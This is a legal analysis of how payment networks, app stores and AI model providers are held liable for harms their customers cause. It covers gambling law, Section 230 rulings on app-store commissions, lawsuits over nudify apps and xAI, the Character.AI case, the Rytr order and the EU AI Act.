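Congress took a more direct approach to online gambling. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 prohibits gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most payments for illegal online bets. It also required regulators to write rules for payment companies, which had to comply from June 2010. The rules require card networks, banks and other payment companies to have written procedures that are reasonably designed to identify and block the forbidden payments. A company can break the rules by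 having poor procedures, even if it didn't want illegal bets to succeed.

The rules assign each duty to whichever company can carry it out, regardless of how much that company earns from a bet. An acquirer checks what kind of business a new merchant runs. The network provides a code for gambling, and the issuer can decline payments that carry it. For bank transfers and cheques, the rules exempt most of the banks involved and focus on the one that deals directly with the gambling business.

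The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used general consumer protection law against payment companies. One ran Qchex, a website that let people create cheques on a bank account without properly verifying that the account was theirs. Fraudsters used it heavily. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held the company liable for its own unfair practice, whether or not it meant to help the fraudsters, and upheld an order to give up about $535,000 in revenue. The Supreme Court has since taken away the power the FTC used to obtain that money, but the FTC can still seek orders that change how a company operates.

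Another FTC rule is closer to complicity. It prohibits anyone from substantially helping a telemarketer if they know of the telemarketer's fraud or deliberately avoid knowing. In 2017 the Eleventh Circuit held a card processor, Universal Processing Services, jointly liable under this rule with the people who ran a telemarketing scheme for the full $1.7 million taken from consumers. Universal's liability was not limited to the fees it had earned.

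Settlements can require payment companies to police their merchants in detail without any finding of liability. In 2020 the processor First Data agreed to pay more than $40 million and to screen and monitor its high-risk merchants, after the FTC accused it of ignoring warnings about fraud. States bring similar cases. In July 2026 a New York court let most of the state attorney general's fraud case against the operator of the Zelle payment network go forward, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026).

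The card networks impose the most specific duties themselves. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required the banks of adult websites to make sure each site verifies the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in its material. The site must also review material before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven business days. Mastercard adopted these rules after a public scandal, and they go beyond what any court had required of a payment company.

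Writing a rule does not make a network legally responsible for every breach of it. A customer sued Visa because merchants were adding surcharges that its rules prohibited. Goldman's *Visa Isn't Liable for Underenforcing Its No-Surcharge Rule* reports that the court dismissed the claim. The customer had not alleged that Visa knowingly let the merchants continue, or that it had promised perfect compliance. The Pornhub plaintiffs instead accuse Visa of waiving its standards for one merchant that it had reason to distrust.

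### Lawful businesses that lost their payments

The gambling law also shows why payment companies block lawful payments. It protects a company from lawsuits for blocking a payment it reasonably believes to be illegal, but gives lawful merchants no similar protection. When New Jersey opened legal online casinos in 2013, many banks kept declining deposits to them. A bank lost a small fee if it declined a lawful bet, but risked trouble with its regulator if it allowed an illegal one.

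A bank can pay more in a settlement over merchant fraud than it earned in fees from handling the payments. In 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million after the Justice Department accused it of ignoring signs of fraud by merchants that used one of its processors. The bank had earned roughly $850,000 in fees on the approximately $2.4 billion that the processor moved through it, or 35 cents for every $1,000.

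That case was part of Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2013 and used banks to reach fraudulent merchants. A banking regulator had published a list of merchant types it considered higher-risk, including payday lenders, ammunition sellers, dating services and pornography. Most of these businesses can operate legally. Republican members of Congress and payday lenders accused officials of using the list to push whole industries out of the banking system. The regulator withdrew the list in 2014, and in 2017 the department said the campaign was over. Banks rarely explain why they close an account, so the number of lawful merchants that lost accounts because of the campaign is still disputed.

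A single official can sometimes get payment companies to cut off a merchant. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, demanding that they stop serving the classified-advertising website Backpage. Both did so within days. Dart had turned to the card companies because he could not stop Backpage by suing it. In *Backpage v. Dart*, the Seventh Circuit held that he had probably violated the First Amendment by using veiled threats to cut off a website that also carried lawful advertisements.

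Dart was right about much of what Backpage was doing. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution. The court's objection is still valid because the card companies had cut off both lawful and unlawful advertisers, with no procedure for telling them apart.

In July 2025 a private Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, caused a similar cutoff by asking payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve removed a number of adult games from its store, Steam, and added a rule against content that might break its payment companies' standards. A smaller store, itch.io, feared losing the ability to take payments at all, so it hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Many of these games were lawful, and some had nothing to do with rape or incest.

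Developers then struggled to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve said that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage the brand, and that Mastercard had spoken only to the processors and their banks. Both statements can be true, because a vague rule can become stricter as it passes down a chain of companies, each trying to avoid a penalty from the one above.

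Adult performers describe similar effects. In a complaint about Mastercard, the ACLU (2023), a civil liberties group, objects to policies that restrict the wording of titles and ban material showing certain sex acts. According to Riverfront Times, the 2026 ruling against Visa may lead payment companies to drop small, law-abiding performers who cannot afford lawyers. The FTC, which pursues processors for screening too little, has also warned Visa that denying people access to financial services may break the law if it causes them substantial and unjustified harm.

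The photo app shows why a company that earns little from a customer may drop it entirely. Suppose serving the app carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a $1 million penalty, an expected cost of $1,000. A card network that earns $130 a month from the app would be better off dropping it, even though 92 percent of the app's images are innocent. A model provider that receives $15,000 a month and spends $10,000 on computing would still make $4,000 after the same expected penalty, so it has a reason to keep the app and look for a way to block only the abuse.

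### What applies to model providers

A provider that hosts its model would struggle to use the arguments that won Visa the *Perfect 10* case. Visa processed payments for pictures that already existed, whereas the provider's machines make the photo app's pictures. Visa could only put financial pressure on a website, but the provider can refuse individual requests. It can often read the request and inspect the image, while a card network sees little more than an amount, a date and a type of merchant. The provider therefore has less excuse for ignoring abuse, or for cutting off an entire app when a filter would do. A provider whose model runs on the developer's own machines has less power to stop abuse than Visa, which could at least stop processing payments.

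A model provider's threat to drop a customer may also be less effective than a card network's. Visa and Mastercard handle most card spending in the United States, and MindGeek had no good substitute when Visa suspended it. An app that loses one model can often switch to another or download free weights. This limits the damage when a provider wrongly drops a lawful app, but it also helps abusive apps keep operating. Providers could block those apps by sharing a list of banned customers, as acquirers do, though other providers would then also reject a lawful developer who was listed by mistake.

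The allegations against Visa apply to AI most directly where a provider makes exceptions. Suppose the photo app's provider normally suspends customers after three confirmed reports of abuse, but lets this app continue after ten and advises its developer to rename the "undress" feature. The provider would have given the app special treatment and helped the developer hide what the app was doing. An internal message justifying the exception by the app's monthly payments would weaken the provider's position under any of the three contracts. A revenue share would make such a message more likely if the feature sold well.

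## Does taking a commission make an app store answerable for its apps?

App stores resemble AI providers more closely than card networks do. Apple and Google inspect an app before they offer it, can remove it later, and may keep 30 percent of what people spend inside it. In the United States, they also have a defence that most suppliers lack: Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provides. The companies say this defence also covers the money they collect, and several lawsuits over gambling apps are testing that claim.

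### Review, payment and commission

Apple's reviewers check each iPhone app a developer submits against published guidelines, then approve it or send it back. Google does much the same for Google Play. Both companies can also act after approval. Hoodline (2026) reports that a start-up sued Apple for abruptly removing several of its apps and withholding more than $500,000 in revenue. Because Apple collects the money, it can cut off a developer's income as well as its access to customers.

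An app store's review can miss harmful uses. An AI photo app usually sends pictures to a model on a remote server, so its behaviour can change without a new version for the store to review. An app approved as a harmless face-swapping tool may also put a stranger's face on a naked body.

Many apps are free to download and earn money by selling subscriptions, extra lives or virtual currency. In a court brief, Apple (2026) explains that its in-app purchase system handles only digital content like this, not physical goods or services. Apple collects the customer's payment, keeps a share of the revenue as its commission, and sends the rest to the developer.

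The usual rate has long been 30 percent. In 2021 both stores introduced a 15 percent rate on up to $1 million of a developer's annual sales. Lawsuits and regulation have since reduced the fees for some kinds of sales and in some countries. If the photo app sold all its images through a store at 30 percent, the store would receive $30,000 a month, twice what the model provider earns. Of that, $2,400 would come from the abusive images, or about $6,200 if abusers paid triple.

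### Does a store that charges for safety owe safety?

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over rules that kept rival stores and payment systems off the iPhone. Apple argued that its control protected users' security and privacy, and that the commission paid for the technology it licensed to developers. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit accepted both as legitimate business reasons.

Apple's later fees suggest that little of the commission pays for handling payments. After a court ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment pages, it charged 27 percent on most sales made through those links, only three points below its usual rate. The trial judge held Apple in contempt in 2025, partly because of that charge.

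One could reasonably argue that if part of the remaining 27 points pays for keeping the store safe, Apple owes its customers that safety. But the argument doesn't depend on the fee being a commission. A building inspector who bills for an inspection and skips it cheats the customer, whether the bill was a flat fee or a percentage of the house price. An inspector who works for free but tells a buyer that the roof is sound also takes on some responsibility. In both cases, the duty comes from what the inspector led people to believe. Apple also reviews free apps that earn it no commission, and it would be odd to say that it may review those carelessly.

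The argument also applies only to people who rely on the store's review. Someone who loses savings to a fraudulent app may have trusted the store's assurances, but a woman whose colleague uses an app to make a fake nude from her photograph may never have visited the store. Her claim would have to rest on the harm to her and on what the store knew and could have prevented.

Section 230 makes a specific promise easier to enforce than a general duty of care. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman said that Yahoo had promised to take down offensive profiles of her and then failed to. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim that Yahoo had carried out the task carelessly, because it considered removing profiles to be a publisher's work. But it held that Section 230 did not block a claim based on the promise.

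A general assurance that a store is safe may not count as such a promise. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports on a proposed class action that accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while the store offered many fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. A California federal judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs try again.

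### When income falls outside Section 230

*Gonzalez v. Google* (2021) concerned money that an online service paid out. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom ISIS killed in its 2015 attacks on Paris, alleged that Google had shared YouTube advertising revenue with the group. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar this claim, because Google could stop such payments without changing anything on YouTube. But the claim failed because the family had not shown that Google paid ISIS for a terrorist purpose, or that the payments were large enough to be substantial help. The Supreme Court later set aside the judgment for other reasons, so the decision no longer binds other courts, though they can still find its reasoning persuasive.

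A store's commission goes the other way, from the wrongdoer's customers to the store. If a store gave up the commission but kept processing the payments, the harmful app's developer would keep more of each sale.

In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), two young men sued over sexual videos of them as children that had spread on Twitter. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claim that Twitter had benefited from trafficking. Edelson PC, the players' law firm in the gambling case, says in its *Plaintiffs-Appellees’ Response Brief* (2026) that the judges reasoned that Twitter could avoid the unlawful benefit only by removing posts, which is a publisher's job. The court allowed claims that Twitter had made such material hard to report and had been slow to alert the national centre that handles reports.

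The gambling cases rely heavily on another Ninth Circuit decision, *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). The city had prohibited home-rental websites from completing bookings for unlicensed properties. The websites earned a fee from each booking and argued that Section 230 protected them. The judges disagreed, because the websites could leave every listing online and refuse the unlawful bookings.

In 2024, in *Calise v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook, the Ninth Circuit drew two questions from its earlier decisions. The first is whether the duty a plaintiff asserts comes from the company's role as a publisher. The second is whether the company could fulfil that duty only by monitoring other people's content. The court held that Meta was immune from the claim that it had unjustly kept the advertising money, because it earned that money by publishing the advertisements.

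### The casino lawsuits

Social casinos are apps that imitate slot machines. Players start with some free virtual chips, and when the chips run out, they must wait for more or buy them. Players can win extra chips but cannot exchange them for cash. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that one of these games was illegal gambling under Washington state law.

Players began suing Apple, Google and Meta in 2020, according to MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps*. They accuse the companies of processing payments for illegal gambling and keeping 30 percent. One player, Ben Kramer, estimates that he lost $220,000, on which the commission would be $66,000. In its brief, Edelson PC says that players spend $6 billion a year on social casino chips, and that the three companies kept $120 million of the $400 million spent on one app. The companies' commissions total more than $2 billion,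 according to news reports of the lawsuits.

In 2022 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, sorted the accusations into three theories of liability. He held that Section 230 protected the companies when they promoted the casinos in their stores and when they helped developers attract players and increase revenue, but not when they processed payments for chips. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the first appeal without deciding whether he was right, because he had ruled on the theories rather than on each legal claim.

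Davila reached the same conclusion about payments in *In Re* (2025), a September 30 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. "Payment processing is not an act of publishing," he wrote, comparing it to hiring workers or paying taxes, which publishers also do. The gambling laws would apply equally to PayPal or Stripe, which publish nothing, so applying them to Apple did not treat Apple as a publisher.

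On this reasoning, the immunity doesn't depend on the size or form of the commission. A store that charged 50 cents per purchase would be in the same position as one that took 30 percent, because both would be handling the payment. A store that let developers use outside payment companies but still charged 27 percent might be better protected, because it could argue that it earned the money by listing the app, just as Meta earned its money by publishing advertisements.

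The trafficking case against Salesforce went forward because the company had given tailored help to a harmful customer. But Judge Davila ruled that Section 230 protects app stores when they provide similar business support, so plaintiffs could not base a claim on that support alone. He doubted that the immunity would prevent them from citing it as evidence.

### Is a commission a stake in the bet?

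Section 230 determines only whether a lawsuit can proceed. The players also had to show that the companies had broken a law, and lost most of those claims.

Many states let people who lose money at illegal gambling recover it from the "winner." Davila's court held that in nine of the states in the lawsuit, a winner must have risked losing something on the game. Suppose a player buys $10 of chips, and Apple keeps $3. Apple keeps that $3 whether the player's next spin wins or loses, so it has risked nothing on the game and is not a winner under this rule.

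The players replied that Apple did risk something, because a player who wins many chips will buy fewer later. Davila thought this was too speculative, since the player might stop playing or never buy chips again. An Illinois court had reached a similar result in 2010 for credit card companies that took a percentage of gambling payments.

Kentucky's highest court, by contrast, held in 2020 that a "winner" includes anyone who takes part of the money that a gambler loses, even without risking anything. The case concerned an online poker company that took a percentage of the bets. Davila therefore let the Kentucky claims against Google and Meta proceed. The same 30 percent commission can make a store liable in one state and not in another, depending on whether the law bases liability on making the bet or on receiving the money.

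| Claim | Ruling in 2025 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of gambling losses from "winners" in nine states | Dismissed | No spin changes the store's commission |
| Recovery of gambling losses in Kentucky | May continue | Taking part of the lost money can be enough |
| Consumer protection, outside California | May continue | The players alleged that the chip sales were illegal |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The players did not dispute that these claims repeated their others |
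| Federal racketeering | Dismissed | The stores did not direct the casinos, and buyers got the chips they paid for |
| California law | Dismissed permanently | The state's courts refuse to settle claims about gambling |

The racketeering claim failed partly because a company has to play some part in directing a criminal enterprise to be liable. The players alleged that the stores could withhold payments, but not that the stores used this power to influence the casinos. Davila called the stores "passive contributors" at best.

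The photo app's store would be closer to the harm than Apple is to a losing spin. A player who buys chips may never use them, and loses nothing on the slot machine until the chips are gone. But when the photo app sells a finished abusive image, the payment and the wrong are part of the same sale. The payment is therefore harder to describe as an earlier, separate event, though this does not prove that the store intended the abuse.

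### The arguments on appeal

Davila allowed the companies to appeal again before any trial. The best argument for the stores is that publishers have always taken a cut. Apple points out that a bookshop or publishing house collects money for a work, keeps a share and passes on the rest. Section 230 protects a store that distributes a free app, and Congress wrote no exception for paid apps. Google (2026) similarly argues that distributing content for pay is publishing. In the companies' view, the players have recast an ordinary complaint about harmful content as one about payment processing.

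The players answer that a company that sells content can also do things that are not publishing. "A bookstore may have a cafe, but it does not publish croissants," Edelson PC writes. The stores would have the same relationship to the casino apps if another company took the payments. The players compare the stores to the cashier's cage in a casino, where gamblers exchange money for chips.

This answer works better for chips than for many other purchases. A chip exists only to place a bet, so a court can treat its sale as part of the gambling. When someone buys an electronic book through an app, the sale delivers the book, and the payment is hard to separate from the publishing. An image from the photo app is more like the book than the chip, which could help the store.

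The two sides also disagree about what the stores would have to do. Apple notes that it may lawfully process a subscription to *The New York Times*, so a chip purchase differs only because of the app's content. To find the unlawful payments, Apple would have to examine how millions of apps use what they sell and check the laws of 50 states. In the home-rental case, the websites could compare an address with a city list, but there is no official list of illegal casino apps.

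Davila replied that the stores could leave payment processing to other companies, and would then not need to look at any app's content. He accepted that this could cost each store millions or even billions of dollars, but still considered it an alternative.

That reply may apply too broadly. By the same reasoning, Twitter could have avoided benefiting from the abuse videos by giving up advertising, without removing any posts. The Ninth Circuit did not treat that as a realistic choice. Davila acknowledged that no earlier decision explains how to tell when monitoring is necessary, and that another judge might have disagreed with him.

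The players suggest a less drastic approach. When a casino developer asks a store to process payments, the store could examine the request and refuse it, but leave the app in the store unchanged. This seems more practical, since both stores already review apps and sign agreements with developers. But a reviewer would still need to look inside the game to learn what the chips do, and the judges will have to decide whether that is the kind of monitoring that Section 230 prevents.

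The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that supports the players, argues that Section 230 should not block a claim just because a company would have to look at content. Its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) describes the "moderator's dilemma" that led Congress to pass the law. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts because it had tried to remove offensive ones. This gave other services a reason to stop moderating, since they could become liable for everything they missed. EPIC thinks Section 230 should block a claim only if the duty comes from publishing and would force a company to remove content. A duty to refuse to process a payment meets neither condition.

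Davila read the Ninth Circuit's decisions differently. He thought a duty to monitor was enough for immunity even if it came from something other than publishing. He also saw a problem with that rule, because a company that promises to remove harmful posts must look for them, yet such promises are enforceable under *Barnes*.

The appeal appears to be undecided. EPIC's case page, *In re*, lists no ruling after EPIC filed its brief on July 17, 2026. If the players win, their remaining claims could proceed, but the ruling would not establish that the commissions were unlawful.

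The timing of a Section 230 ruling also affects how much pressure a lawsuit puts on a company. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a company has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Apple and the others could appeal early only because Davila certified his order and the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear them. Without such permission, a store that loses the argument about payments may face years of litigation before an appeals court considers it.

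### Apps that undress people in photographs

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could undress people in photographs. It estimated that the apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had brought in $117 million in revenue. These totals cover everything people did with the apps, including harmless edits, so they don't measure the amount of abuse. If every sale had carried a 30 percent commission, the stores would have received about $35 million. Apple removed some of the apps after the report.

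The group looked again in April and found that people could still reach such apps by searching the stores for words like "nudify" and "undress," and that the companies ran advertisements for similar apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). Both stores prohibit such content. A news summary under the same headline reports 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue for the apps in the April report. The two reports probably cover different sets of apps, so the change in figures doesn't show a trend. Apple removed 15 apps, and Google said it had already suspended many of those in the report.

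The findings are evidence that review was ineffective, but they cannot show that the commission was the reason. Reviewers may have missed what the apps could do, or the stores may have put too little effort into review. The advertisements and search results are harder to excuse, since a store can block a search for "undress" without inspecting any app. It would help to know whether free apps with the same features stayed in the stores for less time than apps that earned commissions.

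San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, has made the money part of a legal complaint. His office first sued the makers of such tools, including the operators of 16 websites in August 2024. It had sued the operators of 22 "nudifiers" by February 2026, when Mantzarlis interviewed him for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). In July he sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 more apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google Play. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools.

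In its letters, the city accuses Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal fake pornography by hosting the apps, processing their payments and taking a cut, TechSpot reports. It gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and end their relationships with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), which describes the complaint as about payments rather than content moderation. No court has ruled on the accusations.

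The commission probably matters less to the accusation of aiding than the letters do. If an app slipped through review and paid the standard rate, Apple and Google could say they treated it like any other app, the defence that worked for Twitter in the ISIS case. That defence would be harder to make if a city had named the app, with evidence of what it did, and they kept selling its images after the deadline.

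If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Davila, a court could make a store stop processing payments for an undressing app, as the city demands. Section 230 is more likely to block the city's demand to remove the app, because deciding what to offer is a publisher's choice. Yet removal would do more for the people in the photographs, because an app that lost only the store's payment processing might show advertisements or send customers to a website to pay, and continue making the same pictures.

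## How does the law now treat AI providers whose customers cause harm?

Many apps that undress people in photographs run on another company's model. In March 2026, three teenagers in Tennessee sued one such model provider, xAI, which develops the Grok models. Their lawsuit concerns a provider, a deployer's app and an end user who used the app to commit a serious crime.

### The suit against xAI and Stability AI

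An acquaintance of one of the girls suing xAI turned ordinary photographs of them into sexual images and traded them online, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, filed in a California federal court. Police arrested him in December 2025. Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that he used an unnamed phone app, not Grok's own chatbot or Musk's social network X. The police told one girl's mother that the app ran on xAI's technology.

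That statement by the police is the main support for the claim that a licensed model was involved. The lawyers allege the rest "on information and belief," a phrase for what plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove. They believe that the app had a licence from xAI or bought access some other way, and that xAI's servers made the images. They reason that a company with a secret model runs it on its own machines, because a customer with a copy could leak it. They also point out that on January 28, 2026, xAI announced an interface for generating images and videos and named five businesses that use it. But that was after the arrest, so the announcement doesn't show what the app was using in 2025.

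The lawyers allege that xAI made money by licensing Grok to outside companies, often abroad, which then sold subscriptions to their own customers. They describe this as an attempt to "outsource the liability." Lieff Cabraser's case page, *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation*, calls the licences an additional source of profit. Its description of the licensing business doesn't mention a percentage of the app's revenue, and the theory would be the same if xAI charged by the image.

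The complaint contains 13 claims. Three rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly produced, distributed or possessed sexual images of them as children. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of violating this law directly, because its machines allegedly made, stored and sent out the images. A victim can recover $150,000 without proving any particular loss, even if xAI earned nothing. Most of the other claims, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, depend on xAI having left out safeguards.

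xAI's income matters to three of the claims. Under California's law on the commercial use of a person's likeness, victims can recover the profits from that use as well as their losses. The unfair competition claim seeks disgorgement of revenue. In both, income affects how much xAI might have to pay more than whether it is liable. The third claim uses the federal trafficking law, under which a financial benefit is essential.

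That claim requires a "commercial sex act," and the lawyers argue that making and trading the images was one. xAI could answer that the man altered ordinary photographs and that no child took part in any sexual act. If the court sides with the lawyers, a provider could face trafficking claims over fake images of children, and an ordinary licence fee might be enough to count as a benefit.

The parties will also dispute what xAI knew. The lawyers argue that nobody can build an image model that makes sexual pictures of adults but never of children, so xAI must have known that allowing the former would lead to the latter. xAI could reply that knowing what a model can do is different from knowing what one app is doing with it, a distinction that helped Twitter and the gun makers in the Supreme Court. Timing may also help xAI, because the posts in which Grok's account acknowledged altering photographs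 of real girls date from the last days of December 2025 and the first of January, too late to show what xAI knew when the man made most of his images.

After a public outcry in January, xAI limited some of Grok's image features on X to paying subscribers. The lawyers say this only ensured that xAI would profit from all the abuse. The restriction did give xAI income from each remaining user, but a paywall also reduces the number of users and leaves payment records that can help police find them. xAI charged a flat monthly fee, so its income did not rise with each image.

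Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test Section 230. The lawyers stress that the model creates each picture and that the user controls nothing after typing the request. If a judge agrees, xAI would count as the source of the pictures, and Section 230 would not protect it because the law covers only content that comes from someone else.

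In July 2026 the lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion image models. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the new plaintiffs' abusers allegedly used xAI's own Grok service. One woman's stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images from a single childhood photograph. In her case xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, was both provider and deployer, so it can't blame an intermediary.

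In the new complaint, the plaintiffs also allege that the Tennessee man's app relied on Stability AI's tools. An app can use more than one model, so this doesn't contradict the earlier allegation about xAI. But the plaintiffs will have to show which model made which images.

Stability AI generally can't see what people do with copies of its models, and users can remove its restrictions. The case against it therefore concerns what it did before release. The company filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and some users complained of censorship. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that this version was much less popular than those before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. Annika Martin, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the company loosened its safeguards "for profit."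 Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong."

If Martin is right, a company that earned nothing directly from many copies of its model weakened its safeguards because it wanted popularity. Lieff Cabraser wants to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual content using apps built on Stability AI's models, and proposes a separate class for victims of Grok.

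The court has issued no publicly reported decision on whether these claims are valid. In September 2026, a California federal judge refused to pause a separate case, brought by women over sexual deepfakes of them, or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That ruling is easy to mistake for a decision on whether the claims in the first case are valid.

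### How Google stayed in the Character.AI case

An earlier lawsuit went further against a supplier. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had once worked on similar technology.

In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and let most of her claims proceed, including those against Google. One theory treated Google as the maker of a part of the app. Under product liability law, such a company can be liable if the part is defective or if the company had a substantial role in building it into the finished product. Google argued that Garcia had identified no Google part inside the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that the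 judge relied on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development.

Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character AI by selling it cloud computing while knowing that its product was dangerous. Garcia alleged that Google had known this since 2021, when it had safety concerns about the founders' earlier chatbot. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done since then to fix the problem. Such evidence might have shown that Google thought the app was safe.

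Garcia also portrayed Google as a financial backer, but Google said it had only a licensing agreement and no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. The licence gave Google the right to use Character.AI's technology, whereas in an ordinary model sale the customer gets the right to use the provider's. Neither theory of Google's liability required it to own part of the company or take a percentage of its subscriptions. Google stayed in the case because of the technology and computing it had allegedly supplied and what it allegedly knew.

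A Google spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A provider whose model runs inside the photo app could not say the same, because the model is the part that makes the pictures. Conway's reasoning could apply more easily to such a provider than it did to Google.

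No jury tested the theories. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing on January 7, 2026, showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreement as "in principle." JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. Other judges may find Conway's ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

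### The rise and fall of the Rytr order

A regulator can act before any victim sues. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool by subscription, of giving its customers the means to deceive people. The tool offered to write dozens of kinds of text, including customer reviews. A user could enter a few words about a product and receive a detailed review full of claims that the user had never made. Some subscribers had produced thousands of reviews.

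The FTC relied on an old doctrine under which a company itself breaks the law if it gives others the means to deceive consumers. A supplier of false labels is the traditional example. The doctrine doesn't require the supplier to share in the proceeds, and Rytr had no stake in what its subscribers' products earned. Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final order, issued in December 2024, barred it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, but required no payment.

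Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the FTC had not identified any posted review that was false and that a tool for drafting reviews also helps honest customers. The majority thought a service that invents details about a product had little legitimate use. Like the disagreement over sugar and morphine, this one concerns how much a product's lawful uses protect the company that sells it.

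One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chair in 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. In December the FTC set the Rytr order aside, saying that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that a tool's potential for misuse was not enough to condemn it.

The withdrawal left the doctrine in place, so the FTC could still use it against a tool whose main purpose is deception, or against a supplier that knows its customers are deceiving people. Rytr was a deployer that had built its service on OpenAI's language models. The FTC took no action against OpenAI in the case.

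### What European law attaches to a price

The European Union's AI Act includes rules specifically for providers of *general-purpose* models, which can perform many tasks and which other businesses can build into their products. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them since August 2026.

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators. It must also give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. This includes instructions for integrating the model and the provider's acceptable use policy. The Act calls these businesses "downstream providers" and calls organisations that use the finished system "deployers". The provider must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary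 of the model's training data. None of these duties requires it to check what the photo app does with the model.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose a "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They have these duties even if they give the models away.

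Providers of other models can lose an exemption by charging money. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and the necessary technical information, does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. But under the Act's explanatory notes, the exemption does not cover suppliers that charge for a component or make money from it in some other way, such as through required technical support. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the same idea to models, and also exclude licences that allow only research or require commercial users to buy a separate licence.

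A provider that charges €1 for access therefore loses the exemption, as does one that takes 30 percent of every sale. This makes sense if the aim is to spare volunteers and researchers the paperwork, because charging any price is a rough sign that the supplier is running a business. The amount a provider earns does affect the maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That turnover includes all the company's revenue, not only what it earned from the customer concerned.

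The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, but they can seek damages under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive replaces a 1985 law and states that software, including AI, is a product. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* predicts that the directive will make compensation for defective commercial AI software easier to obtain.

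A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, and the victim can then collect the full amount from either. A model inside an app can be such a component.

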